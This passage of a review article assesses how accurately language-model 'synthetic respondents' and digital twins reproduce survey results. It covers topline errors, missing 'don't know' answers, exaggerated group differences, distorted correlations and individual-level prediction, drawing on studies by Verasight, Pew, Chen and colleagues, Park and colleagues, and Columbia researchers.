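Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because adding respondents does not remove the model's own error.

Newer and larger models have not helped much either. In the June 2026 test, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well, and each was more accurate on some questions. Combining GPT with Claude barely changed the error, which suggests that models from different companies make similar mistakes. A year of upgrades from GPT-4o onwards did not produce a steady gain, but these comparisons include no models released after spring 2026, so later ones could do better.

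Results are also hard to repeat when the model changes. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an earlier test of ChatGPT against the American National Election Studies, found averages close to the real ones but too little variation around them, and the results changed over three months.

Two changes to the procedure helped. One was asking GPT-5.4 to reason through the person's party, ideology, voting history and media habits before answering, which cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. That is a larger benefit than step-by-step reasoning produced in Verasight's 2025 test or in the experiments by Ahnert and colleagues. One possible reason is that the 2026 prompt listed what to consider and in what order, while the 2025 prompt only told the model to think carefully.

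The other useful change was to ask the model directly what percentage of the country would give each answer, and then shift all the individual answers until the total lay halfway between the two estimates. This helped most on difficult questions about recent events. However, half of the adjustment then comes from a plain forecast that involves no synthetic respondents at all, and a researcher who wants only a topline could ask for that forecast and skip the other steps. (Pasting current news into each profile's prompt mostly made the results worse.)

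Morris and colleagues also attribute 3.0 of the 6.6 points of error to the LLM, by subtracting the 3.6 points by which the predicted party, vote and other political traits missed the real figures on average. This subtraction doesn't really work because the 3.6 points measure errors on a different set of questions, and an error in the partisan mix can either add to an error by the LLM or cancel it.

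### Why familiar questions do better

There are two likely reasons why synthetic samples do well on Trump's approval rating, and they have different implications.

Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, and many of them are in the models' training text, so a model may simply be repeating them. If so, even a perfect estimate of overall approval would add nothing to the published polling averages. The fair baseline is last month's average, which is free and usually close.

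Evidence from psychology also suggests that models rely on memory. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the wording of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings matched people's ratings significantly less well after the changes, though the size of the drop varied by model. If a model had learned how people judge such situations in general, small changes should matter less. Schröder and colleagues recommend comparing the models' ratings with people's again for each new experiment.

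The second reason is that party predicts some answers well. The most accurate results in the January 2026 test included those for restricting Black Lives Matter protests (an error of 2.5 points) and for interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park (3.8 points). The model had probably not seen many polls about the theme park, but every profile included the person's 2024 vote, which is a good guide to who would want to go. The question about military operations in Iran fits the same pattern. It concerned recent events, yet its error was less than half that of the Venezuela question. The Iran question asked people to judge a president's policy, and such judgements tend to follow party, while the Venezuela question asked how much people had heard.

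The worst results in January were for questions about personal experience and everyday judgement. The model missed by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, and by 30 points on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. Nothing in a profile made of age, income, state and party shows whether a doctor once ignored somebody's symptoms. (These are the extremes among 52 questions, so luck probably contributed to both the best and the worst.)

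Morris and Leff conclude that a synthetic sample needs training text that contains information about how different groups feel, and a question on which those groups differ predictably. The council's question about closing the city centre to cars would probably meet the first condition poorly, unless local pollsters had already asked it, and the second only moderately well. Good polls already exist for most questions that meet both conditions.

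### "Don't know" and rarely chosen options

In the first Verasight test, about 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did. The synthetic sample also contained essentially no such answers on the zoning question.

The answer format explains much of this. When a model has to choose one option and favours the most likely, it may never choose "don't know", even if its internal probabilities are exactly right, because "don't know" is rarely the most likely answer for anyone.

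Leaving out "don't know" answers also distorts the others. Suppose 45% of people say yes to a question, 35% say no and 20% don't know. A synthetic sample with the correct ratio of yes to no but no undecided respondents will show 56% yes and 44% no. The mean error across the three answers is 13 points, and a proposal without majority support appears to have it.

Asking the model to state probabilities reduces the problem. The June 2026 test did this, but its prompt also told GPT-5.4 how common "don't know" should be. It suggested rates of 2 to 5% for presidential approval and vote choice, 8 to 15% for questions about the economy or immigration in general, and 18 to 35% for obscure policy questions. A pollster who knows the usual rates can reasonably suggest them, but the share of "don't know" answers then comes partly from the pollster.

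The instruction may even have made the estimates worse. The prompt named statehood for Washington, DC, budget trade-offs, third parties and deportation as subjects on which many people have no opinion. Questions on those four subjects had the largest errors after the one on Venezuela. These questions may just be difficult, but the model may also have overestimated how many people were undecided.

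GPT-5.2's errors were more obvious on questions that allow several answers. One such question in the January 2026 test asked which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight, with options from a house cat to a velociraptor. Questions of this type had 77 options in total, and GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of them for anyone. Four of those 24 were each chosen by more than 30% of real people, and one of the four by 40%. GPT-5.2 usually selected only one or two obvious answers, and it sometimes combined an option with "none of the above". Morris and Leff left these questions out of their averages and advise against using LLMs for them.

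On single-answer questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to do the opposite: it tended to overestimate rare answers and underestimate common ones. For every percentage point in an option's real share, the synthetic share rose by only 0.82 points on average. Morris and Leff suggest that the model spreads its answers more evenly when it is uncertain. This pattern seems to contradict Pew's finding, repeated in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), that synthetic respondents portray some answers as nearly universal.

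Both can be true, because a slope below 1 can also arise when a model gives the majority to the wrong option. If real people split 70 to 30 on every question, and a model always gave 100% to one option but chose the more popular one only two thirds of the time, options with a real share of 70% would get 67% on average and those with 30% would get 33%. The slope would be 0.83, even though every estimate was as extreme as possible. Researchers should therefore look at the individual questions before applying a correction that stretches all the synthetic results away from the middle.

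Rare answers need particular care. An estimate of 9% for something that 3% of people do is off by only 6 percentage points, but a company that plans its production on that estimate will make three times as much as it needs.

### Evidence in favour

A benchmark that generated 189,696 synthetic profiles from a Chilean opinion survey had a more favourable result, with an accuracy of over 0.90 on questions about trust. Accuracy here means the share of synthetic answers that match the real person's answer. On a question with two options, an accuracy of 0.90 means the topline is off by at most 10 points, and usually by less, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If 6% of the answers are wrongly "trust" and 4% are wrongly "distrust", the topline is off by 2 points.

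This result is more impressive the more divided the public was. If 92% of people distrust political parties, a program that answers "distrust" for everyone has an accuracy of 0.92 without using the profiles. The Chilean figure also applies only to the trust questions. Still, it is a good result from outside the United States, where most tests have taken place, and it shows that synthetic answers can come close on subjects other than party politics.

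Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes another favourable study, in which a team led by the London School of Economics (LSE) gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in seven samples: two from opt-in panels, one from the paid-task platform Prolific, two from aggregators that combine several sources, and two recruited through Facebook and Instagram. The subjects included personal finances, shopping, social media and British support for Ukraine. The team then compared the answers with those from Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic audiences. Electric Twin funded the study, and its co-founder Ben Warner helped to lead it.

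Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between the human samples from different services, even though the team used the same recruitment targets and weighted every sample by age, gender, education and past vote. With about 1,100 people per service, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 4 points between the highest and lowest of seven samples. The rest must come from differences in who the services recruit or how those people answer, and the study attributes most of it to who they recruit.

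On most questions, Electric Twin's results fell within the range of the human samples. Michael Muthukrishna, who led the study at LSE, described this as evidence that a synthetic audience can "stand in for a human panel". That conclusion is too strong, because an inaccurate estimate can still fall within a wide range. If estimates of a party's support from seven panels range from 25% to 45%, a synthetic estimate of 44% passes even if the true figure is 30%. Adding another poor panel could widen the range and make the test easier to pass. The study gives more reason to distrust cheap human samples than to trust synthetic ones. It does correct a common unfairness in this field by not treating whichever human sample is at hand as the truth.

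### Comparison with opt-in online polls

Many companies that consider synthetic respondents would otherwise buy an opt-in poll, in which people volunteer, often for a small payment. Probability-based panels recruit people selected at random. In a 2023 comparison with government statistics and other benchmarks, Pew found an average error of 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 for probability-based ones.

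Opt-in polls may also be getting harder to trust. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) describes a growing problem with bogus respondents, who may be people rushing through for the money or automated accounts that use AI. They distort results especially for Hispanic and young adults, and removing them is difficult. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways to screen them out. One of these, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it also removed genuine people.

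The average error of Verasight's strongest synthetic poll, 6.6 points, is close to Pew's figure for opt-in samples, but the two are not directly comparable. Pew's benchmarks were mostly facts about people's lives, while Verasight compared its synthetic answers with opinions from its own online panel. Any error in that panel adds to the 6.6 points or partly cancels them. On questions submitted by outside researchers, the synthetic error was 14.5 points, more than twice Pew's figure for opt-in samples.

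Elections allow a cleaner comparison because the votes provide a true answer. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 US Senate races, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages on the same day. The gap is smaller than the tests on unfamiliar questions would suggest, but elections are also among the subjects the models have the most information about.

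## Comparing groups and relating one answer to another

A synthetic sample can get the overall percentage right while getting every group wrong. Suppose half of the city's residents drive to work, and 45% of drivers and 55% of everyone else want to close the centre to cars. Total support is 50%. A synthetic sample in which 20% of drivers and 80% of the others want the closure also gives 50%, but it would lead the council to expect sharp conflict between two groups whose support differs by only 10 percentage points.

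Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, offers a way to measure this. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The between-group part of the variance depends on how far each group's average lies from the overall average. The within-group part comes from disagreement among members of the same group. In a group where a share p answers yes, the variance is p(1 − p).

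| | Real residents | Synthetic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Support among drivers and others | 45% and 55% | 20% and 80% |
| Total support | 50% | 50% |
| Variance between groups | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| Variance within groups | 0.2475 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of variance between groups | 1% | 36% |

Statisticians call the share in the last row η² (eta squared). Knowing whether someone drives barely helps predict their opinion among the real residents, but it helps a lot in the synthetic sample. Because η² depends on the square of the gap, a gap six times too wide makes η² 36 times too large.

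### Group differences in two large surveys

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared η² in real and synthetic answers. They used ten questions from the 2016 to 2024 waves of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered 63 countries. The American profiles gave each person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones gave each person's age group, sex, education and country, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Four models either chose one answer for each person or gave a probability for every option.

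The main baseline was a "demographic lookup" table, built from half of the real respondents. It returns the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, or among a broader group if too few people match. Chen and colleagues also defined a "stereotyping index", the model's η² minus the real respondents' η². It is positive when a characteristic predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

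The table gives the results when the models chose one answer.

| Source | Correct answers, GSS | Correct answers, WVS | Median index, GSS | Median index, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.048 | 0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.051 | 0.136 |

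No model beat the lookup table, and the larger model in each family had the higher stereotyping index. On some questions, the stereotyping was much worse than the medians. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, since the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranged from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. In the models' answers, political views explained up to 67% of the variation. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the real variation and 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

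A researcher who checked only the toplines could easily have missed this. When the models gave probabilities, their overall distributions on the American questions were close to the real ones, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023. (This format has its own risk with small models: 85% of Llama 8B's replies to the WVS questions were unusable.)

Chen and colleagues then examined what would happen if a company used the synthetic answers to choose a target group. For each question and characteristic, they found the group with the highest share of answers at the top of the scale. In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. Sonnet's answers put the wrong group highest in 50% of cases on the GSS and 72% on the WVS. In 28% of the WVS cases, they showed a gap of at least 25 points where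 the real gap was 10 points or less. For example, when the question was whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, Sonnet's answers differed by 74 points between education levels, while real answers differed by less than 5.

Targeting the wrong group does not always matter much. The real groups differ by at most 11 points in their confidence in banks, so even the worst choice of group loses only 11 points. A bank would probably lose more by running separate campaigns for the left and the right when the two hardly differ.

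The medians probably overstate the problem, though. The human figures come from the full surveys, while the models' come from only about 100 simulated people per question. Split into seven political categories, that is about 14 people each. If half of the people in every category held some opinion, the highest and lowest of seven groups this small would still differ by about 36 points on average by chance. Chance would also produce an η² of about 6%, which is similar to the median index on the GSS. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because the WVS sample has about 91 simulated people per question. Equally small samples of real people would often point to the wrong group too, so a fairer test would calculate the human figures from samples of that size. But chance cannot explain the most extreme results, such as the 67% for banks.

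### Why studies disagree about groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that LLMs "flatten" identity groups, making the simulated members of a group too much alike. Chen and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of flattening. Smith and colleagues at Pew also found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, by contrast, simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar.

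A fifth study found differences of roughly the right size. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete questionnaires about work. The researchers then changed one detail of a profile and measured how much the answers shifted.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson | Variety within identity groups | Too little |
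| Chen and colleagues | Share of variance between groups | Too high |
| Smith and colleagues | Differences between demographic groups | Too large |
| Morris and colleagues | Answers by party, with party predicted from other traits | Too close to 50/50 |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Effect of changing one detail of a profile | About right for job role, somewhat small for education |

Synthetic responses can flatten the variety within groups and also exaggerate the differences between them. Both effects increase η², the share of variance explained by group membership. Suppose two equal groups average 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each. Group membership then explains about 4% of the variance. If the synthetic averages are exactly right but the standard deviation within each group is only 0.5, it explains 50%, even though the difference between the groups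 is not exaggerated.

Chen and colleagues' results show strong signs of flattening. When they ran the same GSS prompt twice, Sonnet's answer changed only 1.1% of the time, so it nearly always gave the same answer for people with identical profiles. Real people with similar profiles disagree much more, which is why a table of their most common answers is right only 59% of the time.

This also helps explain the inflated gaps. If 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement, and a model always chooses the likelier answer, the synthetic groups will show 0% and 100% agreement. The prompt's instruction to base the prediction "only on this profile" may have widened the gaps further. But Sonnet's median index on the GSS was no lower when it gave probabilities (0.104), so the single-answer format is probably not the whole explanation.

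Verasight's result is harder to reconcile with the others. Its synthetic Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its synthetic Republicans not right-leaning enough. Morris and colleagues call it paradoxical that the poll still did not make Black voters, young people or graduates, who all lean Democratic, look more divided than they are.

The way they built the profiles probably explains this. They predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each based on demographics and location. Among 100 people with the same demographics and location, 50 might be Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 50 might be Republicans who voted for Trump. Predicting party and vote separately is like tossing two independent coins, so about 25 of the 50 synthetic Democrats will have voted for Trump. An LLM will reasonably give these people mixed opinions, which pulls the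 Democrats' average towards the middle. The 100 synthetic profiles still include the right numbers of Democrats and Trump voters, so the average for their demographic group can be about right.

Verasight's first test, in 2025, used people's real party instead, and the models did exaggerate at least one group's views. According to Futurism, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. Morris reports in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* that the average error for demographic groups was 8 points and that errors for some small groups reached 30. Some of this error is noise in the human data, since a group of 100 real people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

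In the Lithuanian test, changing whether an employee had a managerial role moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 among the human respondents. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among the respondents. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human data did not support a gender difference either. These models may have done better because attitudes to work are less tied to political identity than the American questions on which Chen and colleagues found the largest exaggerations. The human figures are imprecise because the survey had only 263 respondents.

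Exaggerating the gaps between groups therefore seems to be the usual error when profiles describe real people and the question is politically charged, but the exaggeration is too inconsistent to correct by shrinking every gap by the same factor. In the Eurobarometer test by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, for example, its size varied greatly between models.

Researchers who need only group percentages may do better to predict the distribution of answers than to simulate individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier propose a framework for doing this in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*. It was consistently more accurate than repeatedly querying simulated individuals, and much cheaper. Its accuracy also varied more predictably between demographic groups and questions, so pollsters have a better chance of knowing in advance which estimates to distrust.

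### Relationships between answers

Social scientists often care more about which opinions go together than about any single percentage, and exaggerated group differences distort these relationships too. Suppose the council asks drivers and non-drivers a second question, about raising parking fees, and support is again 45% and 55% in reality but 20% and 80% in the synthetic sample. If the two answers are unrelated within each group, the correlation between them is 0.01 among real residents and 0.36 in the synthetic sample. The council would conclude that the two opinions go together, when the correlation comes almost entirely from the exaggerated difference between drivers and non-drivers.

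Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this kind of pattern in real data. They compared 28 LLMs with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. Their main measure was the share of variation that a single underlying dimension could explain, which in American politics one would expect to be something like a left-right scale. This share was substantially higher in the synthetic answers than in the real ones. The synthetic answers also lacked smaller patterns, such as those that arise when people combine opinions from different political camps.

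Controlling for the profile traits weakened the links between opinions far more for the LLMs than for people. The synthetic correlation in the council example also disappears when drivers and non-drivers are analysed separately. Real people's opinions are also linked by things that demographics do not capture, such as their experiences or their friends.

The same weakness appears in regressions, which estimate how much an answer changes with a characteristic such as age when other characteristics stay the same. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT answered questions about how warmly people felt towards various groups. Its average answers were close to the real ones, but the regression results often were not. ChatGPT did worse when the profiles left out party and ideology, which is a problem for anyone who builds profiles from census data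 alone.

Too little variation in the answers also makes regression estimates look more precise than they are. Halving the spread of answers around the regression line halves the standard error of an estimate, the same effect as interviewing four times as many people. A relationship too weak to detect in 1,000 real interviews may look statistically significant in 1,000 synthetic ones. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, so another researcher who words the prompt slightly differently might not find the same relationship.

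Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested relationships between answers in more detail. The human data came from a 2020 survey with 68 questions on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. They combined six properties of the answers, including their distribution, correlations and consistency, into a single score. The best of the 37 LLMs scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that imitates the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 when fitted to other employees' answers from the survey. The real answers of the 100 people the LLMs simulated scored 0.89.

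The LLMs generally got the direction of relationships right. But their answers were too coherent, and each simulated employee used too little of the rating scale, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points across answers, compared with 1.19 for real people. A simple classifier could separate the synthetic answers from the real ones almost perfectly. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real people's answers eliminated these differences.

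Two further checks show what this would mean for a study. In one, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a regression on synthetic answers and used it to predict those of real employees. It had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average for everybody, compared with 0.28 for a regression trained on real people. (The −0.14 is an average across models, so it may be too harsh on the best ones.)

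The other check looked at indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. The original survey was designed to test whether attitudes to change affect performance by way of engagement. The LLMs' answers showed a significant indirect effect on four of the seven paths where the human data showed none. A survey of 263 people can miss weak effects, so some of these may be real. But answers that are too coherent would also produce false effects, and a researcher with only synthetic data could not tell them from the real ones.

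Synthetic answers may therefore be useful for a pilot study that only needs to know roughly whether two things rise together. They are a poor basis for estimating how strong the relationship is, or for choosing between theories that predict different causal paths. For a researcher who already has some human data, the copula is a better first choice, since it did as well as the best LLM and costs almost nothing to run.

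### Whose opinions models reproduce best

The best-known early study of this question is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023). In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's summary, it found that GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans and came closest to those of moderate Democrats. Such comparisons can mislead, however, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model can appear close to a group merely because the group's answers are evenly spread. A synthetic sample also requires a model to imitate other people, and this ability is different from the model's own leaning.

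Newer tests directly measure how well models imitate people. Pew's finding that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults partly fits the earlier findings. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that synthetic copies of individual people were more accurate for those with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Copies of moderates may be more accurate partly because a guess near the middle of a scale is never far from a moderate's answer.

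In Verasight's 2026 poll, the error was largest for Democrats, at 13.8 points, compared with 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. This does not fit a simple pattern in which models predict answers accurately for the left and inaccurately for the right. If the explanation based on separately predicted traits is correct, the ranking depends on how Verasight built the profiles as well as on what the LLM had learned about each party.

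These differences matter most when a company or government uses synthetic respondents to stand in for people who rarely answer surveys. If those people are poorer or less educated than average, the models are likely to be worst at imitating them. The error may not show up in the overall results if the group is small.

### Accuracy outside the United States

LLMs are trained mostly on English text, so one would expect their answers to be less accurate for countries where English is not the main language. An early study by Durmus and colleagues, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also summarise, found that models' answers leaned towards those of Western, English-speaking and urban populations.

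The results from Chen and colleagues support this less strongly than they first appear to. On the WVS, the models' single answers were correct 14 to 22 percentage points less often than the lookup table's, whereas on the GSS the best model almost tied with it. But many WVS questions use ten-point scales, on which an answer of 6 counts as wrong if the person chose 7. Measured by distance, the gap was much smaller, with the best LLM missing by 1.83 points on average and the lookup table by 1.74. The models were usually not wildly wrong about people in other countries.

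The language of the questionnaire may matter less than the information the model has about the country. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė put the same questions to the models in Lithuanian and in English, the answers differed by an average of only 0.26 points per question and correlated at 0.89. Translating the prompt into English is therefore unlikely to fix a model's poor information about Lithuanian workplaces.

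The models also have difficulty reproducing differences between countries. In the Eurobarometer test, some of the synthetic country averages were only weakly related to the real ones, so a company using them to decide where in Europe to launch a product could easily choose the wrong country. When international surveys already cover a question, their published country averages are a better starting point.

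## Predicting how a particular person would answer

Some uses of synthetic respondents depend on accurately predicting how individual people would answer. A company may want to know which of its customers would like a new product, and a survey researcher may want to fill in a question that some respondents skipped. For such tasks, researchers use digital twins of real people. Twins usually predict people's answers somewhat better than demographics alone, but the improvement is much smaller than the best-known accuracy figures suggest.

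### Building and scoring a twin

Most twins work like other synthetic respondents, with no extra training, but their profiles contain much more information about the person. This may come from a long interview or questionnaire, or from earlier waves of a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly over the years.

To test the twin, the researcher holds back some of the person's real answers and compares the twin's answers with them. The simplest score is the share that match exactly. Many studies instead give partial credit for near misses:

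accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. This measure can give high scores to poor predictions. A program that answers 4 for everyone scores 71% if equal numbers of people choose each of the seven points.

Researchers therefore also calculate the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers to the same question. This measure gives no credit for answering 4 for everyone.

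### What "85% as accurate" means

In the best-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. GPT-4o then received each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) as that person. GPT-4o reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered the same questions again two weeks later.

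This is a normalised accuracy, the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose a resident answers 100 questions, and two weeks later gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her twin matches 68 of her original answers. The normalised accuracy is 68/80 = 85%, even though the twin got 32 of the 100 answers wrong. The real figures were similar, with twins matching 68.85% of answers and people repeating 81.25% of their own.

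Dividing accuracy by consistency makes some sense, because nobody can fully predict answers that change within a fortnight. But accuracy can exceed consistency. Suppose an undecided person answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, at random. She gives the same answer twice in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), while a twin that always says yes matches her answer in 70%. The twin's normalised accuracy is therefore 121% (70/58).

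A bigger problem is that even a very poor prediction gets a high normalised score. In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a retitled version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o and dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions. The table shows the new results. Its last column places each method on a scale from 0% (always giving a question's most common answer) to 100% (matching people's own consistency).

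| Prediction | Answers correct | Normalised accuracy | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from both | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

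A method that ignores the person has a normalised accuracy of 75%. The interviews are still useful, because they close half of the gap between that and 100%, while demographics close almost none of it.

The 2024 version concluded that interviews work better than survey answers, but in the new version the two tie. The newer model may explain this. The survey twins' task also became easier, because the researchers removed only the questions the twin was answering, whereas in 2024 they removed every answer in the same category as the question.

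Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### The Columbia tests

The interviews are not public, so a group at Columbia University collected a public dataset. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans, covering personality, reasoning, money and other topics. The group held back 88 of the questions and repeated them in a fourth session to measure how consistently people answered. Twins run on GPT-4.1 mini had an accuracy of 71.7%, with partial credit, which is 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when repeating their own answers. Random guessing scored 59.2% on the same measure, and the study did not test twins given only demographics.

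The group's next study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, added that comparison and made the test much harder. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to privacy, and compared their answers with those of their GPT-4.1 twins on 164 outcomes.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without an LLM | 0.629 | 0.00 |
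| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, which is not statistically significant. They raised the correlation to 0.197, but this means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Other settings and models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much, and the best combination reached a correlation of 0.232.

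The correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. In the paper's example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the answers based on full information show which person feels less in control.

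The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to the person's own answers. The personal information thus moved the twins' answers in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. The twins' answers also showed more trust in other people, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, than their human counterparts' did.

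The twins also knew too much. In the data from Toubia and colleagues, 98.8% of them correctly said that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations. In another question, about 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death for a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the twins.

The Columbia correlations are much lower than the 0.78 that Park and colleagues reported for personality in 2024, but they measure something different, because Park's team calculated the correlation across the five personality traits within each person. Most Americans rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a twin with an average personality would still correlate well with most people. In the 2026 version of the paper, twins built from demographics had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the average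 score on each trait.

The choice of measure cannot explain all the disagreement between the studies. With both interview and survey data, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the person's answers 73% of the time and matched the answers of a twin without personal information 64% of the time, the reverse of the Columbia pattern. The newer model may be better at using the information. The information was also more closely related to the questions, because these twins had the person's answers to the rest of the GSS, while the Columbia twins had to predict answers in new studies on varied topics.

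Results from five games played for real money point to the second explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting people's choices was 0.29 for twins built from a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire, 0.27 for twins built from demographics alone, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone. The extra information did not improve predictions of how much someone would share with a stranger.

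### Which information about a person helps

Three tests from 2026 used existing European surveys. As with simpler profiles, the relevance of the information seems to matter more than its amount.

The most favourable results came from the German Socio-Economic Panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three small open models up to 728 earlier answers from each of 500 people, plus 38 demographic answers. The models then predicted each person's answers to 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the Columbia figure. One of the models scored 65 to 66% without personal information, 71% with the demographic answers and 76% with all the answers.

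The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from Columbia's results. The researchers split one large questionnaire at random, so the data given to each twin often included answers on the same subject as the held-back questions. Many of the held-back questions concerned migration, housing, jobs or income, and only 4% concerned attitudes, values and personality. A model can infer a lot about someone's finances from the fact that they rent a small flat and work part-time, but it is harder to infer how they feel about hiring algorithms.

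Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a stricter test. They built digital twins of Dutch panel members from answers given before 2023 and tested the twins on later answers. In the main test, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the later ones from the panel's regular questionnaires, so the two sets overlapped less. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly without personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the earlier answers most related to the question. The best result from any model was 53.6%.

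The Dutch twins did best on questions that had few options and on which most people agree, and for people who tend to give common answers. They did worst for people with unusual answers, for whom a personal prediction would improve most on a simple average.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. It compared twins given seven demographic facts with twins given about 175 survey answers, using the small model Qwen3-14B. The baseline was a random forest trained on other people's answers to the same question. Several authors work for the insurer AXA, and one co-founded Simile. The table shows five of the 15 questions. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well predictions match people's chosen categories.

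| Question | Measure | Demographics | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to work full-time after 63? | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| How likely are you to reach a given age? | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| How satisfied are you with your life? | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| How is your health? | F1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| What will €2,000 grow to in two years at 10% interest? | F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

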